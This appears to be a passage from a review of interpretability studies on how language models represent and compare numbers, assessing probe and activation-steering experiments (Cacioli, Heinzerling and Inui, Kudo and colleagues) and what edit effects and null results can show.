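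The Weber fraction of 0.20 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.36, and it describes Llama's answers poorly. An observer with that fraction should be right about 57% of the time when two quantities differ by 5%, and almost always when one is three times the other, but Llama scored 75.2% and 89.2% respectively. Its errors on the easy pairs suggest that it sometimes misread an expression, rather than that it represented magnitudes imprecisely.

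The failures are also hard to interpret. Mistral scored 50.0% when it compared plain numerals, and Cacioli concludes that it lacks a working readout for comparison. But Mistral got at least 97.6% of the numeral comparisons right in the first editing experiment, so the problem may have been the prompt format. The questions about time and distance mixed units, as in comparing a year with 200 days, and a check showed that the models represented the same quantity differently in different units. Cacioli had planned to run a single-unit version in that case but did not. The models may therefore have failed at converting units rather than at comparing magnitudes.

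For the edits, Cacioli fitted a linear probe to the logarithm of the number and added its direction to the hidden state at four strengths, with ten random directions as controls. The planned test failed. It used plain numerals, and the models found these so easy that the edits had little room to change anything. Cacioli then repeated the test with 200 prompts of the "three dozen" kind:

| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Compared with random directions |
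|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.1 times |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.2 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.9 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.3 times |

In each model, the logarithmic geometry was clearest in the later layer. Cacioli concludes that early layers contribute to the comparison but the later geometry does not, at least under this kind of edit.

The evidence for such a sharp contrast is weak. The paper gives two conflicting values for the effect at Llama's layer 23, 0.011 and 0.001. The first is more than a third of the effect at layer 5, and the second is about a thirtieth. In Mistral, the later direction beat random directions by almost as much as the earlier one did. Even the largest effect changed the probability by only 2.8 percentage points.

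The direction is also uncertain. The averages for 26 numbers can differ along at most 25 directions, so a probe could have any weights along the other 4,071 and still fit them perfectly. Cacioli checked that the main direction of variation followed the logarithm of the number, but did not test several probe directions against each other. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the contrast between layers comes from an analysis done after the planned one failed.

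*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up on the boundaries between numbers with different digit counts, reports the same pattern in Llama. Edits changed the model's confidence by 0.621 at layer 5 and 0.018 at layer 16. However, even the weak effects at later layers were 10 to 34 times those of random directions, compared with 1.2 times in the first experiment. Edits also raised confidence at layer 5 but lowered it at layer 8. Cacioli ran both experiments, so this is not an independent replication.

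### Moving a birth year

Some edits to number representations have large, orderly effects. Heinzerling and Inui (*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, 2024) asked Llama 2 models for facts such as birth years, populations and elevations. They used partial least squares to find directions in the hidden state at the person's or place's name that predicted the model's answer. For birth years, seven directions in the 13-billion-parameter model explained 91% of the variance.

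They then added each direction at 80 strengths, covering the range found in their training data, and tested 100 new names per property. Asked when the philosopher Karl Popper was born, the unedited model correctly answered 1902. As the researchers added more of one direction, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1968 and 2012. Negative strengths lowered it to 1880.

Editing along the direction most closely related to birth year changed the answer for Popper less consistently than editing along the fifth direction. The rank correlations between edit strength and answer were 0.91 and 0.98, respectively. With the most closely related direction, moderate negative strengths produced 1619, but stronger negative ones returned the answer to the 1800s. This is only one example, but it shows why testing a single probe direction can underestimate what edits can do.

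The rank correlation measures whether the answers move in order, not how far they move. For the German town of Zittau, adding a population direction raised the answer from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The direction clearly influenced the answer, but it would be poorly suited to changing it from 40,000 to 50,000.

Heinzerling and Inui also checked whether the edits affected other properties. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53, so its birth-year direction was barely specific to birth years. Some side effects are reasonable, since someone born later usually dies later. But they suspect that the smaller model relies largely on a general direction from small to large, and uses the question to convert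 a position on it into a year or a population.

### When the answer forms during written reasoning

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues used swaps to find out when a model works out an answer. CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A typical problem was A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. The models restated the equations, wrote B = 5, and then worked out A = 6.

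The researchers trained a separate probe for every token and layer on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no equations with the training set. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the written reasoning began recovered B 50.5% of the time and A 17.9%. Accuracy for each variable exceeded 90% only around the step where the model wrote its value. Nine models followed this pattern.

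Kudo and colleagues then replaced the model's hidden states with those from a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time. Swaps in the written reasoning often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while swaps in the problem statement had little effect. For example, when the model was about to write B = 5, changing its states at "B = 2 + 3" in the reasoning affected the result. Changing them at the same equation in the problem statement did almost nothing, even though probes could partly decode B there.

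Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute the answer as they write and that the written reasoning faithfully reflects this computation. The swaps support the first claim for these short problems, but the original problem may matter more than the swaps suggest. The researchers kept the written text fixed during each swap, so when they changed the model's states at the original problem, the model could still get 2 and 3 from its own restatement. The null result therefore shows that the earlier states were unnecessary once the model had written the numbers out again.

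The swaps also replaced entire hidden states, including information about the operands and variable names, so they show which parts of the text the answer depends on, but not whether it depends on the directions the probes used. The researchers acknowledge that the states contain mixed information.

### What an effect shows

If editing a representation along some direction changes the model's answer, that direction can affect the answer, but the model may not normally use it that way. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the successful vectors were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the models, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to a natural size.

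Researchers can check how much a probed direction *u* contributes to a model's answer by comparing the size of the edit needed to change the answer with the natural difference between the hidden states. Suppose the hidden states for 12 and 14 dots are usually 2 units apart along *u*. If adding 2 units changes the answer from 12 to 14, *u* can account for the whole difference. If it takes 20 units, the model probably distinguishes the two counts mainly in some other way.

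The same caution applies to the 22 directions that Juan and colleagues found, because an algorithm selected them for their ability to change the answer. However, the evidence that the model normally uses these directions is stronger than in most steering experiments, since each swap used values from a real problem and the directions also worked on new problems.

### What a missing effect shows

A null result can come from testing the wrong direction. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studies additions where changing one carry would change one digit of the answer. Probes could decode the carry, but adding their direction at one token and layer worked no better than adding three other directions of the same size. The paper concludes only that this direction can't control the answer by itself.

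The directions that affect a model's answer can differ between models even when the same features are decodable. Juan and colleagues found that the 11 most periodic directions recovered 84% of the full effect of a swap in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B.

An effect may also appear later than expected. When Juan and colleagues swapped only their 13 hidden directions between problems, the model gave the other problem's complete answer in just 3.2% to 6.4% of cases. But the directions strongly influenced the second digit once the first was in place, so a researcher who looked only at complete answers might have wrongly dismissed them.

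The effect of an edit also depends on its layer and strength. By layer 23, Llama may already have compared two quantities, so changing their magnitudes there would be too late to affect the answer. An edit may be too weak to change the model's answer, or so strong that it disrupts the answer altogether.

Finally, later layers may restore what the edit changed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered it with accuracy only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. To counter this, Heinzerling and Inui edited five neighboring layers at once.

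If changing the number direction doesn't change the answer, swapping the whole hidden state at the same layer and token helps narrow down the cause. If the swap changes the answer, the location matters, and the researcher should look for other directions there. If it doesn't, no single direction at that location could have been expected to work, and the next test should cover more tokens or layers.
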